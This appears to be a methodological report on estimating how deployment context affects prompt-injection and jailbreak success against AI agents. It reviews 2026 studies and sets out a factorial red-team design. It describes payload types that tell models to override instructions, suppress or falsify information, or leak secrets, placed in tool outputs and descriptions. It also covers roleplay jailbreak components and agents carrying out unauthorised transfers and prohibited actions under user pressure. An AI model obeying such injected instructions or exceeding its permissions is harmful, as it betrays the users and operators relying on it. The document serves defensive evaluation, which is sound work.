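Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, combined planned and unplanned variation in one regression to study how the instructions given to a red team affect its success rate. A language model rewrote each of five real sets of instructions for three risk domains (autonomy, physical and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An automated attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and tried them on five models, which gave 20,812 usable results.

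Feffer and colleagues analysed them with a logistic model that had random effects for the original template, the risk domain and the target model. These are the unadjusted success rates:

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate | How it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Detail about the risk: low, medium, high | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% | Researchers set it |
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% | Researchers measured it afterwards |
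| Examples of harm: absent, present | 14.4%, 21.7% | Fixed by the template |
| Definitions of harm: absent, present | 18.7%, 15.1% | Fixed by the template |

All four properties were statistically significant in the regression, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The researchers assigned the level of detail, so each template appears at every level, while examples and definitions never vary within a template. A template with examples may also have a better structure or a more persuasive tone, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could explain part of these effects.

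The 20,812 results come from only five templates, so they provide less evidence about the effect of examples than their number suggests. Suppose an analyst shuffled the label "has examples" among the templates to see how often chance alone would produce so large a gap. There are at most ten ways to assign the label, so the p-value could not be lower than 10%. Random effects for templates are appropriate, but five templates allow only a rough estimate of how much templates vary.

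Long instructions had a slightly higher raw success rate than short ones, but adjusting by regression reversed the order. Length wasn't assigned either, so neither order is good evidence of what would happen if someone shortened a given set of instructions.

In the statistical model, a risk domain one standard deviation above average multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a target model one standard deviation above average multiplied them by about 1.31. Feffer and colleagues conclude that what a red team looks for matters nearly as much as which model it tests, though three domains and five models are too few to make that comparison precise. Still, the attacker, its method and the judge were the same throughout, so a red team that wrote fuller instructions for coding than for customer service could plausibly create a gap of several points between the two success rates.

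### When more tasks cannot help

Psychologists developed generalizability theory to measure how much a score depends on the conditions of a test, such as the choice of questions or examiners. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each condition and predicts how much more reliable the scores would be with more questions or examiners.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to leaderboards that rank models on ordinary agent tasks. Its main dataset has 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Most benchmarks were run with two scaffolds, and none with more than three.

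For $t$ tasks and $s$ scaffolds, the reliability $R$ of a ranking of models is:

$$R = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{task}}}{t} + \dfrac{V_{\text{scaffold}}}{s} + \dfrac{V_{\text{noise}}}{ts}}$$

The numerator, $V_{\text{model}}$, is the variance due to lasting differences between models. In the denominator, $V_{\text{task}}$ measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, $V_{\text{scaffold}}$ measures how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them, and $V_{\text{noise}}$ measures the remaining noise. A reliability of 1 means that the scores rank models by lasting differences alone. Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by $t$ but not $V_{\text{scaffold}}/s$, so reliability has an upper limit that only adding scaffolds can raise.

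Reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 across the nine benchmarks, and adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold from the same data had a reliability of 0.935 or above, because the scaffold's effect then counts as part of what the benchmark is measuring.

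Red teams face the same limit when they build one environment per context. Suppose the variance in attack success rate between environments within a context, such as two finance environments, equals the variance between contexts, such as finance and coding. With one environment per context, running more attacks cannot raise the reliability of a ranking of contexts above 0.5. Four environments per context would raise that ceiling to 0.8.

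Many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing from Hardy and colleagues' data, but shared models and scaffolds connect all nine benchmarks, so a chain of comparisons can link models that never used the same scaffold. Each link relies on assumptions about how models, scaffolds and benchmarks interact. Where no chain exists, they warn, priors can still produce an estimate but "cannot supply empirical identification". A red team that used one set of models and payloads for coding and an entirely different set for finance would have no chain linking the two contexts.

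### Logs from deployed systems

A company with agents in daily use may have logs of many more attacks than a red team could run. But attackers chose the targets in those logs, and skilled attackers may prefer one kind of agent. To deal with the same problem in comparisons of language models, Jin and Syrgkanis combined a large log with a small experiment that assigned models at random, and with a simulator that reruns each model on stored inputs.

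They proved that, under their assumptions, the experiment and the simulator are enough to recover each model's true value. The log isn't needed for this, and even a very large log can't replace the experiment. It reduces random error once the experiment has made the comparison valid.

How much logged data helps depends on the size of the experiment. In one test, Jin and Syrgkanis used each method to choose a model for summarising news articles, and measured how far that model's score fell short of the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomised results, the average shortfall was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 using the best method that also drew on a log of 2,000 entries. With 200 randomised results, the experiment alone did about as well, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. These averages are noisy. In a parallel test with a larger log, the average shortfall using the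 experiment alone was 0.0140 with 20 results, although the log's size should not have affected it. Jin and Syrgkanis also built both the logs and the experiments by resampling one stored set of summaries, so real logs may behave differently.

Their theorem doesn't apply directly to deployment contexts, because a context can affect an attack's success without changing the payload, but the same division of labour applies. Suppose a company's log shows that 12% of attacks succeed against its coding agent and 3% against its finance agent. The company then takes 400 logged attacks that could run in either context and randomly assigns half to each. In this experiment, 10% succeed in coding and 9% in finance, a gap of one point with an interval of roughly −5 to +7 points. The log's nine-point gap may still describe the company's total risk correctly, but it is a poor estimate of how context affects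 a given attack, and 50,000 more log entries wouldn't change that.

The company could still use the log to predict which payloads are strong, which would make the experimental comparison more precise, but only if the log and the experiment define success in the same way. Many logs will not meet this condition if they record only detected attacks.

### Field counts of planted instructions

No known field data from 2026 give attack success rates by sector with a usable denominator, such as the number of agent runs that encountered a payload. The closest studies count instructions that people have planted for AI systems to read.

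Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, comments and proposed code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub for text that is hidden from human readers but that agents receive. They confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text aimed at AI systems. Two thirds of these were projects coordinating their own agents, and only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, or about one in 3.3 million items searched. The 43 attacks are a lower bound on all attacks, since the search left out instructions in plain view.

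This rate measures how often attacks are planted, so it is weak evidence of how often coding agents fall for them. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models acting as the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none worked after the researchers removed hidden comments from the text. Estimating an attack success rate in the field would also require knowing which agents read each item and what safeguards they had.

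In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. Rates by topic were higher for job listings, web hosting and shopping sites than for banking and air travel sites. The topics describe the websites rather than the agents that read them, and many of the instructions were attempts to protect content or detect bots, so the lower rate for banking sites does not show that finance agents are safer. The pages also belonged to only 285 hosts, so a few site owners could strongly influence the rate for a topic.

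The researchers tested whether models obey these instructions, but only when summarising web pages, and they used the same sample of 100 instructions for every model. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models reading plain text. We can use the study's counts to roughly estimate how often agents might encounter payloads on a few kinds of website, but not how often those payloads would succeed.

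### What the analyst still has to supply

Where overlap is missing, an analyst can at least calculate how much the missing results could change the comparison. In the invented example, memory-based attacks had no results in finance. If they make up 20% of the mix of attacks that the team cares about, the overall success rate in coding is 26%. In finance it is 8% if memory-based attacks never succeed there and 28% if they always do, so the difference between the contexts is between −2 and +18 points. The logistic model's estimate would be about +12. The team can publish the range or limit its claim to ordinary payloads, for which it has results in both contexts, but it would need new tests to narrow the range.

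Payload features that nobody recorded are harder to adjust for, because the data don't show how much they affect the comparison. An analyst can still calculate how strongly a hidden feature would have to affect success, and how much its frequency would have to differ between contexts, to explain a result. Suppose that, after adjustment, attacks succeed 20% of the time in coding and 10% in customer service. If polished payloads succeed 30% of the time in both contexts and rough ones 6%, polish would explain the whole difference if 58% of the coding payloads and 17% of the customer-service payloads were polished. Somebody who knows how the team wrote its payloads can judge whether that is plausible. If the team kept the payloads, it could also have people rate their polish without knowing the results, and add the ratings to the regression.

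Statistical adjustment cannot establish what counts as part of the context. In the joint testing exercise, Python was still installed in the condition without a Python tool, and agents ran it from the command line. The finding that removing the tool made no significant difference therefore applies to removing a convenient route to Python, and a developer who planned to uninstall Python would need a different test. Similarly, the "local" class in the ActBench reanalysis combines memory, tool descriptions and workspace files because each had too few cases, so its success rate doesn't describe any single carrier that a developer could add or remove.

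The choice of definition also determines which variables to adjust for. If an analyst adjusts for whether the agent has a command line, the coefficient for coding excludes the command line's effect, so it doesn't compare two complete products. If every coding agent in the data has a command line and no customer-service agent does, the regression can't separate the effect of coding from the effect of the command line. To separate them, the team will have to build a coding agent without a command line.

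## Experiments that vary context and payload separately

If a team removed the command line from a coding agent and changed nothing else about its context, that would be an experiment. Several studies from 2026 similarly vary the task, the payload or some feature of the agent's setting according to a plan. None compares coding agents with customer-service agents, but they show how much context can matter when every context gets the same kinds of test, and which other factors can still change with the context.

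### Six tasks crossed with five types of payload

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, attacked language models that turn industrial paperwork into standard records. The six tasks were product records, chemical hazard summaries, maintenance work orders, supplier quotes, quality-control reports and customs classification. Every task received the same five types of payload, which told the model to override its instructions, suppress information, falsify information, break the required format or leak something confidential. They tested five models, placing payloads either in the source document or at the end of the user's prompt.

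This is a factorial design, which tests combinations of the levels of two or more factors (here task, payload type, placement and model). Each task received every payload type equally often, so an unequal mix of types can't explain the differences between tasks.

Attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. Success rates by task ranged from 59.0% for customs to 70.4% for both product records and quality control. Placement made a larger difference on average, with rates of 73.2% at the end of the prompt and 57.0% in the source document. Rates varied most by model, from 10.7% for Claude Sonnet to 89.7% for Qwen2.5 7B.

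Each of these comparisons describes a main effect, the difference one factor makes on average over the levels of the others. An average can hide a lot. Suppression payloads succeeded 78% of the time in quality control and 27% of the time in maintenance. Since each payload type made up a fifth of the trials, the published averages also give the combined rate for the other four types:

| Payload type | Quality control | Maintenance | Difference |
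|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 78% | 27% | +51 points |
| Other four types | 68.5% | 73.3% | −4.8 points |
| All five types | 70.4% | 64.0% | +6.4 points |

The last row shows the main effect of moving from maintenance to quality control. It is a weighted average of the two differences above it:

$$0.2 \times 51 + 0.8 \times (-4.75) = 6.4$$

Quality control has the higher overall rate only because of suppression attacks. The interaction is the difference between the first two rows, about 56 points, which is far larger than the main effect. Maintenance would have the higher overall rate if suppression made up less than about 9% of attacks and the other four types stayed equally common.

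Watson and colleagues conclude that success depends more on the payload and its placement than on the task. This is true on average, but for suppression, the choice of task changed the success rate by up to 51 points, about three times the average effect of placement.

The effect of payload type also depended on the model. Against Claude Sonnet, falsification succeeded in 45% of trials, and no other type succeeded in more than 5%. Against GPT-4o, override attacks succeeded in 30% of trials and falsification in all of them. The researchers suggest that a false correction looks like the ordinary corrections users make. A team that tested Claude Sonnet with override payloads in one task and falsification in another could therefore find a gap of about 45 points even if the task made no difference.

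The study has several weaknesses as a comparison of tasks. Each task had its own output format and its own five documents, which the models wrote from a template. A payload that suppresses specific information also has to name different information in each task. The 51-point gap may therefore reflect the item the model was supposed to leave out, or the form's layout, more than anything general about quality control.

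The paper gives no confidence intervals. If all trials were independent, the interval would be about 5 to 17 points for the gap between the highest and lowest task averages, and about 38 to 61 points for the gap in suppression. Both intervals should be wider, because the trials in each task share only five documents.

A program scored the outputs by searching for text that would show an attack had worked. In one procurement run, Claude Sonnet rejected a false price, used the real one and added a note describing the attempt. A program that searched the whole output for the false price would count this run as a successful attack. Suppression is even harder to score, since a model may leave something out without being told to. The researchers made 150 runs with no attack, which could have shown how often such omissions happened in each task, but they report no success rate for those runs.

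The paper is also inconsistent about the number of payload variants and the name of one model. It describes three variants of each payload, which would require 6 tasks × 5 documents × 5 models × 5 payload types × 2 placements × 3 variants = 4,500 trials, but it reports 3,000, which would match two variants. With 500 trials per task, the six task rates give exactly the reported 1,953 successes, so the total is probably right and the number of variants wrong. The model is called "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" in the list of models and "Claude Sonnet 5" in the results, so it's unclear which version had the 10.7% rate. This shouldn't distort the comparison of tasks if the same version did all six.

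### Retesting a pattern from a benchmark

Experiments can also check whether a pattern in benchmark results holds under controlled conditions. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, tested whether company agents carry out requests that the requester has no right to make. For example, an agent might be asked to approve a payment after a recent notice has lowered the requester's spending limit. The tests use no injected payload. The study measures safety as the share of runs with an unauthorised request in which the agent avoids the prohibited action.

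Across the main benchmark, safety fell as the deciding evidence became harder to assemble. It was 97.8% when the deciding fact was in plain view, 88.1% when the agent had to look it up, and 81.5% when the agent usually had to combine facts from several sources. Within the same items, safety also differed between the last two levels, by 8.6 points (95% interval 2.1 to 15.3). But the content of the cases and the structure of the conversations changed along with the evidence, so these differences don't isolate the effect of making the evidence harder to assemble.

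Zhao and Lin then ran two controlled studies, each with six models. The reminder study used 29 new items and varied both the distance to the evidence and whether the request told the agent which checks to make. The permission study used 28 tasks and changed only the fact that decided whether the action was allowed, along with whatever in the company's records had to change as a result.

| Comparison | Estimate (points) | 95% interval |
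|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark: safety with one lookup minus safety with combined evidence | 8.6 | 2.1 to 15.3 |
| Reminder study: effect of a reminder on safety, one lookup | 0.3 | −2.6 to 2.9 |
| Reminder study: effect of a reminder on safety, combined evidence | 2.3 | −0.6 to 5.2 |
| Reminder study: difference between these two effects | −2.0 | −4.9 to 0.9 |
| Permission study: response to permission with one lookup minus response with combined evidence | 1.9 | −3.9 to 6.9 |

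Neither study detected a penalty for distance, but neither rules one out. The reminder study measured whether a reminder helps, and whether it helps more when the evidence is harder to assemble, but it didn't estimate the effect of distance itself. The permission study did, using a different outcome, which was how often agents completed permitted actions minus how often they carried out prohibited ones. The interval around that estimate includes a penalty of almost seven points.

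Ceiling effects could also hide a penalty. In the permission study, four of the six models took at most one prohibited action in 84 runs, so it is almost impossible to tell whether distance makes them more or less safe. If distance lowered safety by 8.6 points in the other two models and had no visible effect in these four, the average penalty would be only 2.9 points, well within the study's interval. The main benchmark had more room for differences because it covered 12 models whose overall safety ranged from 62.7% to 99.1%.

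The controlled tasks were also a narrower selection. If distance is harmful mainly in long or complicated cases, a study of easily matched tasks may miss the effect. The narrower selection may equally have excluded something else that caused the original pattern, in which case distance was never responsible. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The permission study did establish that changing names, identifiers and other details irrelevant to permission made little difference to how often agents both avoided the prohibited action and completed the permitted one. This rate fell by 1.0 point, and the 90% interval, from −3.3 to +1.3, lies entirely within the five points that the researchers had set in advance as negligible.

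Removing evidence had a clearer effect. Agents carried out the restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the records showed that it wasn't allowed and in 10.3% when the deciding records were missing, a difference of 6.8 points (1.9 to 13.0). In one task, which required adding up data transfers across borders, the rate rose from 11% to 72%. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 failures with missing evidence, and without them the difference was 1.8 points (−0.7 to 4.3). But the researchers picked these four because they had the most failures, and leaving out the worst tasks after seeing the results would shrink almost any difference. The size of the effect probably depends on the task, but the second estimate is likely to be too low for the other 23 tasks.

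### Matched facts and different ways of asking

In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to take a specific action. The two versions in each pair differ in one fact that makes the action safe or unsafe, such as whether a rule allows a file to go to a certain recipient. The four kinds of fact are authorisation, explicit rules, consequences, and scope or consent. Each kind appears in three contexts (code repositories, data handling and access control), with 25 pairs per combination.

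This balance would allow a fair comparison of how models respond to the same kinds of fact in each context, but the paper breaks its results down only by model, kind of fact and way of asking. A breakdown by context would still compare different facts, because a rule about publishing software and a rule about sharing data are equivalent only in form.

The study does show that the way a model is asked can change the result. For each model, the researchers measured how much the unsafe fact changed its response. When they asked GLM-4.7-Flash for a verdict, it called the action unsafe in 59.4% of unsafe cases and 0.6% of safe ones, a difference of 58.8 points. When it had to choose its next action, it took the proposed one in 98.3% of unsafe cases and 100% of safe ones, a difference of 1.7 points. All six models responded less strongly to the unsafe fact when choosing an action than when giving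 a verdict.

A follow-up experiment crossed two features of the action test. One was whether the instructions presented the response as a single decision at a checkpoint or as the next step of ordinary work. The other was whether the agent could only take the proposed action or stop, or could also choose a different action. This table shows how much restricting the choices increased the response to the unsafe fact, in percentage points:

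| Model | At a checkpoint | In ordinary work | Average | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +9.7 | −18.3 | −4.3 | +28.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +8.3 | +32.4 | +20.4 | −24.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | +7.7 | −8.5 | −0.4 | +16.1 |

For MiniMax-M3, restricting the choices had opposite effects in the two settings, and the interval for the interaction, 10.4 to 21.6, excludes zero. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the main effect was close to zero, with an interval from −3.1 to 2.3, and looking at it alone would suggest that the available choices don't matter. If a coding benchmark lets agents do anything while a finance benchmark only lets them approve or stop, the difference in format could create a gap between the two whose direction depends on the model.

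The pairs seem mostly sound. Two reviewers independently checked 120 of them, and in 115 cases both found that only the intended fact had changed. But Chen and colleagues recorded only the agent's first response and never carried out the action, so their results give little evidence about longer runs in which an agent might notice a problem later.

### Giving an agent tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two models on the same banking requests and rules, with and without a tool for transferring money. The rules set a limit of $1,000 per transfer and forbade splitting larger payments to get around it. The requests contained no injected payloads, though some used ambiguity, emergencies or claims of authority to pressure the model.

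With the tool, Llama 3.1 70B broke or tried to break the rules in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on the type of request, and Mistral 7B in 0% to 76%. Without it, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, but Mistral did in 18% of complex requests, 18% of emergencies and 2% of requests that claimed authority. The Mistral results contradict the paper's abstract, which says that both models complied perfectly without tools.

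A model without a transfer tool can't make a prohibited transfer, so the outcome counted for that version was prohibited advice. The reported rise from 0% to 85% therefore combines the effect of having a tool with the effect of changing the outcome. For Mistral in emergencies, both rates were 18%. For complex requests they were 18% and 57%, which is consistent with a real effect of tools. The difference between judging and acting in the SameFact experiment also makes such an effect plausible, but isolating it would require an outcome that both versions of the model could produce, such as a completed transfer form.

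Yu and colleagues also compared an environment that blocked prohibited transfers with one that let them through. For Llama on complex requests, they report attempted violations in 82% of cases when transfers were blocked and completed violations in 41% when they were let through, and conclude that blocking hides many unsafe attempts. This comparison is hard to interpret. They say the model saw the same information in both environments and ran without random variation, so its first action should have been identical. But in their example, it tried one $2,000 transfer in the blocking environment and two $1,000 transfers in the other. Either something else differed between the environments, or the two percentages have different denominators.

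### Trusting and warning an agent

In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) varied a short passage in the agent's instructions. One version said that the agent was "trusted to operate independently" within its normal work. The other said that actions outside normal operations were rare and strictly prohibited, and told the agent to consider the risks of its actions. The researchers ran 1,072 scenarios with both versions on 12 models, for a total of 25,728 runs. Their "attack success rate" is the share of runs that a judge considered unsafe, and it averaged 47.1%.

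The warning lowered this rate for most models and most kinds of risk. It had little effect on the Claude models, which were already so safe that they had little room to improve. It also helped less with robustness failures, such as relying on misleading information or losing consistency over a long task. Because each scenario appears with both versions, differences between scenarios can't explain these results.

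The study had no neutral version, so the comparison can't show whether the warning made agents safer, the expression of trust made them less safe, or both. The warning also combines a prohibition with a reminder about risk, and either alone might have produced any effect it had. A company that gives its agent neither message can't predict from this study what adding the warning would achieve.

The attacker's behaviour changed as well. A language model played a user who pressed the agent to go too far, and it wrote each message in response to what the agent had just done. It urged a warned agent to continue if the agent paused, and it pushed a trusted agent towards the next step if the agent had already crossed a line. The two versions therefore faced different messages after the first exchange. This comparison can show how a warning performs against an attacker who adapts, but not how the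 warning changes an agent's response to a fixed series of messages.

A smaller test by Jia and colleagues bears on whether long tasks are more dangerous. They ran 180 scenarios on five models with a limit of four exchanges between attacker and agent, then again with a limit of ten. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4% (p = 0.035). The increase was largest, from 62.9% to 80.0%, in 35 scenarios designed to let small errors build up. In the INFUSE benchmark, models were no easier to attack on the tasks that took them more steps. The two results are compatible because each extra exchange in Jia and colleagues' test gave the attacker another chance to apply pressure, as well as making the run longer.

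### An interaction that depends on doubtful labels

Interactions are more sensitive to scoring than main effects, because they combine the errors of four conditions. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, provide an example from jailbreaking. They divided the text surrounding a harmful request into three components, called A, B and C here, and tested all eight combinations. A judge labelled each response as harmful, a refusal or "other", which includes safe discussion and fragments too thin to count as help. These are averages over three models:

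| Components present | Harmful | Other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| A | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| B | 26.4% | 9.0% |
| A and B | 65.8% | 10.5% |
| C | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| A and C | 50.5% | 25.8% |
| B and C | 50.9% | 8.8% |
| A, B and C | 80.2% | 15.4% |

Without C, adding A raises the harmful rate by 5.4 points when B is absent and by 39.4 points when B is present. The interaction between A and B is therefore +34.0 points. With C, the corresponding increases are 32.8 and 29.3 points, so the interaction is −3.5 points.

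If some of the responses labelled "other" were actually harmful, the interaction could be different. An analyst can bound it by counting all of them as harmful in the conditions where this would raise the interaction and none in the conditions where it would lower it, then doing the reverse. Without C, the interaction stays positive, between +8.3 and +52.6 points. With C, it ranges from −38.1 to +20.9 points, so its sign is uncertain.

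These limits assume a judge whose mistakes depend heavily on the condition. If the same share of "other" responses were harmful in all four conditions with C, the interaction would stay between −3.5 and −13.7 points. Its sign could change only if "other" responses were harmful more often in some conditions than in others. That is quite possible, because different surrounding text can produce different kinds of borderline answer. Reading a sample of "other" responses from each condition would narrow the range.

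### Isolated features and whole bundles

The designs differ in how much changes when the researchers change the context:

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | Task | Payload types, placements and models | Documents, output formats and details of payloads |
| Zhao and Lin, permission study | Whether the records allow the action | Request, user, tools and unrelated records | Necessary consequences in the records |
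| Chen and colleagues | One safety fact | Task, proposed action and other facts | Little, according to the reviewers |
| Yu and colleagues | Access to tools | Requests and rules | The outcome counted |
| Jia and colleagues | Trust or warning | Scenarios, tools and models | The attacker's later messages |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Three parts of the surrounding text | Harmful request and system instructions | Length of the prompt |

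The permission study and the comparison of matched facts come closest to isolating a single feature. A developer can conclude from them that changing a permission record, or one safety fact, changed what these agents did. Only the comparison of industrial tasks varies the kind of work, but its tasks differ in several ways at once. It can show that one maintenance setup resisted suppression better than one quality-control setup, but not which part of the setup was responsible.

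A result from an experiment that isolates one feature may still not generalize. The permission study covers 28 tasks in simulated companies, and the tool-access study covers only money transfers. Jia and colleagues tested far more varied scenarios, so their finding about warnings is more likely to hold for new tasks. However, it concerns only two passages of text. Watson and colleagues used six kinds of work, each with only one output format, so their result for suppression may not hold for other quality-control reports.

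The choice of models also limits these results. Three of the five models in the industrial study were small open-weight models with attack success rates above 80%, and they largely determine its task averages. In the permission study, most models were so safe that differences between tasks were hard to see. A context effect measured on weak models may disappear on strong ones or persist only for the few payload types that still work, as falsification did against Claude Sonnet.

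Researchers can also combine the two approaches, using a broad comparison to find a gap and a narrower experiment to test what might cause it. For the 51-point gap in suppression, they could give the maintenance and quality-control tasks the same output format and attack the same piece of information in both. If the gap disappeared, the format or the choice of information would be the likely cause, and a company could change the output format without treating every quality-control agent as unusually vulnerable.

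## How to design a factorial red-team study

None of these experiments runs the same attacks on coding, customer-service and finance agents, so a company that needs this comparison has to run its own study. Suppose a company has built four agents on one model, for coding, customer service, finance, and office work such as email and scheduling. It wants to know whether the same attack is more likely to succeed in one context than in another, because it may retrain the model for the context where attacks succeed most often.

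### The question and the 32 cells

Retraining is a decision about the model, so it calls for the fixed-payload effect. The red team defines its estimand as the difference between two contexts in the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged equally over four attack goals and two placements, with the model and its safeguards held fixed. If $p_{cgl}$ is the chance of success in context $c$ with goal $g$ and placement $l$, the effect of context $a$ relative to context $b$ is:

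$$\Delta_{ab} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{g}\sum_{l}\left(p_{agl}-p_{bgl}\right)$$

Each combination of context, goal and placement is a cell. In this table, odd-numbered cells have the payload in a tool's output and even-numbered cells have it in a tool's description:

| Context | Reveal a planted secret | Message an outsider | Alter a stored record | Add a link to the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
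| Customer service | 9, 10 | 11, 12 | 13, 14 | 15, 16 |
| Finance | 17, 18 | 19, 20 | 21, 22 | 23, 24 |
| Office | 25, 26 | 27, 28 | 29, 30 | 31, 32 |

The team builds 40 scenarios per context and runs each scenario once in each of that context's eight cells. That makes 1,280 attack runs, 40 per cell. Ten scenarios per context would be enough for a pilot, but the team could then detect only very large differences.

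The team gives all four agents a file store, a messaging tool and a store of records, so that every goal is possible for each agent. It uses several goals because context may matter more for some than for others. In the industrial tasks that Watson and colleagues tested, falsification attacks succeeded between 74% and 97% of the time depending on the task, while leaks succeeded between 61% and 71% of the time, so a study limited to leaks would have made the tasks look more alike.

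The study needs two placements for a similar reason. When Sakib and colleagues moved identical payloads from tool outputs to tool descriptions, 35 of 78 pairs of models changed order. Gemini 3 Flash's average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 74.6%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. The team also fixes the payload's position within each placement, because *Where You Inject Matters* found that payloads at the end of a piece of content were often more effective.

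### Whole contexts or single features

This design compares whole contexts. The coding agent has a command line, source files and its own instructions, and the finance agent does not share any of these. If the coding agent is more vulnerable, the company will know that this coding setup is weaker than this finance setup, but not which component is responsible.

To measure the effect of the command line, the team could take the 40 coding scenarios, build a copy of each without the command line, and run the same payloads on both versions. Comparing results within these matched pairs cancels out differences in difficulty between scenarios. Adding a command line to the finance agent as well would create a two-by-two design that separates the effect of the domain from the effect of the tool.

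Comparing whole contexts is the better starting point if the company doesn't yet know whether there is a gap to explain, while matched pairs are better if it already has a particular change in mind. The matching can be as strict as in Zhao and Lin's permission study, which changed only one deciding fact and its consequences.

The team can bring some of this strictness to whole contexts by building its scenarios in sets of four, one per context. The scenarios in a set are similar in length, amount of material to read and number of steps. Matching removes the effects of these features, so the team should match only on features that it doesn't count as part of the context.

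### Making the attacks comparable

Within each set of scenarios, all four contexts get identical payload text for a given goal. This is possible because the team plants a secret and a record with the same names in every environment. The same text may still look more natural in one context than in another, so before the test, raters score how well each payload fits each task. The team then replaces payloads whose scores differ widely between contexts.

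The team writes eight wordings per goal, because results from one wording are weak evidence about attacks in general. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried 36 settings of one jailbreak method on Mistral 7B. The best setting succeeded on 81 of 100 harmful requests and the average setting on about 16, yet every request succeeded under at least one setting. The estimand here averages over wordings. The team can also report the best wording and the share of scenarios in which any wording worked, provided every context had the same number of tries.

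Payload writers need development scenarios that are separate from the 40 test scenarios. Otherwise they could tune a wording to quirks of the test, and choosing the wording that did best there would favour those that succeeded by chance. The team sets aside five development scenarios per context and allows the same number of trial runs and the same working time in each context, because payloads developed only in coding would probably suit coding. The team then freezes the payloads, the scoring rules and the analysis plan before anyone runs a test scenario.

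### Controls and judges

Every scenario also gets two control runs with no attack, one for each placement, with harmless text of the same length where the payload would go. This adds 320 runs, for a total of 1,600. Each control run can be checked for all four harmful outcomes, so together they show how often each outcome happens without an attack.

Control runs also show whether the agent can do its ordinary job. A finance agent that gives up early may never reach the payload, which would make it look safe. In the main benchmark of Zhao and Lin, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol tied for the highest safety score, 99.1%, but left 15.8% and 11.6% of the legitimate tasks incomplete.

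A program can score three of the goals by checking messages, records and replies, although detecting a disclosed secret may require a judge if the agent paraphrases it. The team tests its scoring in every context on transcripts written to cause errors, such as one where the agent quotes the payload to warn the user. This seems worth the effort, because Zhao and Lin's original scoring program was right about 178 of 284 such test cases, and adding checks for harm in both versions of each task raised this to 266.

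If a language model does the judging, people should also label a random sample of runs from each context. Arawjo found that running statistical tests directly on a model's verdicts produces too many false positives, sometimes even when the model agrees closely with people. The simplest correction adds the judge's average error in the labelled sample to its overall rate:

$$\text{corrected ASR} = \text{judge}_{\text{all}} + \left(\text{human}_{\text{sample}} - \text{judge}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

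Suppose the judge counts 30% of all coding runs as successes. In a random sample of 100 of these runs, the judge counts 31 successes and people count 24. The judge's rate in the sample is 7 percentage points too high, so the corrected rate for all coding runs is 30 − 7 = 23%. Arawjo's software does not make such corrections with fewer than 15 human labels, but 15 per context would leave the correction very uncertain.

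### Random assignment and run order

The team can't randomly assign scenarios to contexts, since a request to fix a program isn't a finance task. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that such non-random assignment generally biases the estimated effect of a condition. The team therefore has to define the pool of tasks each context represents, for example by drawing tasks at random from the company's own records. If the team writes 40 tasks itself, the result applies to the kinds of task its members tend to write, and one member may happen to write easy targets for coding.

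The team can randomise other choices. For each goal, it shuffles the eight wordings and assigns each to five of the 40 scenario sets. Each wording then appears in all four contexts and both placements, so no context gets stronger wordings than another.

Run order matters because a provider may update a model or have service problems in the middle of the study. Running all the coding tests in the first week and all the finance tests in the second would confound context with date. The team instead treats each set of four scenarios as a block of 32 attack runs, one from every cell, and shuffles the order within the block. It restores files, accounts and memory before every run so one attack can't affect the next.

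### Adaptive attackers

All of this assumes fixed payloads. If attackers revise their payloads after seeing the agent's response, the attempts aren't independent. The unit is then the whole campaign, meaning everything one attacker does against one target within a fixed budget. A campaign might allow 50 attempts or two hours, whichever comes first, and count as a success if any attempt achieves the goal.

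The cleanest design randomly assigns each attacker to one context. With 160 attackers and four contexts, the team could rank the attackers by experience, divide the list into 40 groups of four people with similar experience, and randomly send one member of each group to each context. Every context then gets a similar mix of skill. Attackers shouldn't choose their contexts or switch when they get stuck.

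Forty campaigns per context is still a small sample. If about half of them succeed, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 31 percentage points between two contexts, and a poor chance of detecting a much smaller one. Automated attackers make larger samples affordable, as long as each campaign starts afresh.

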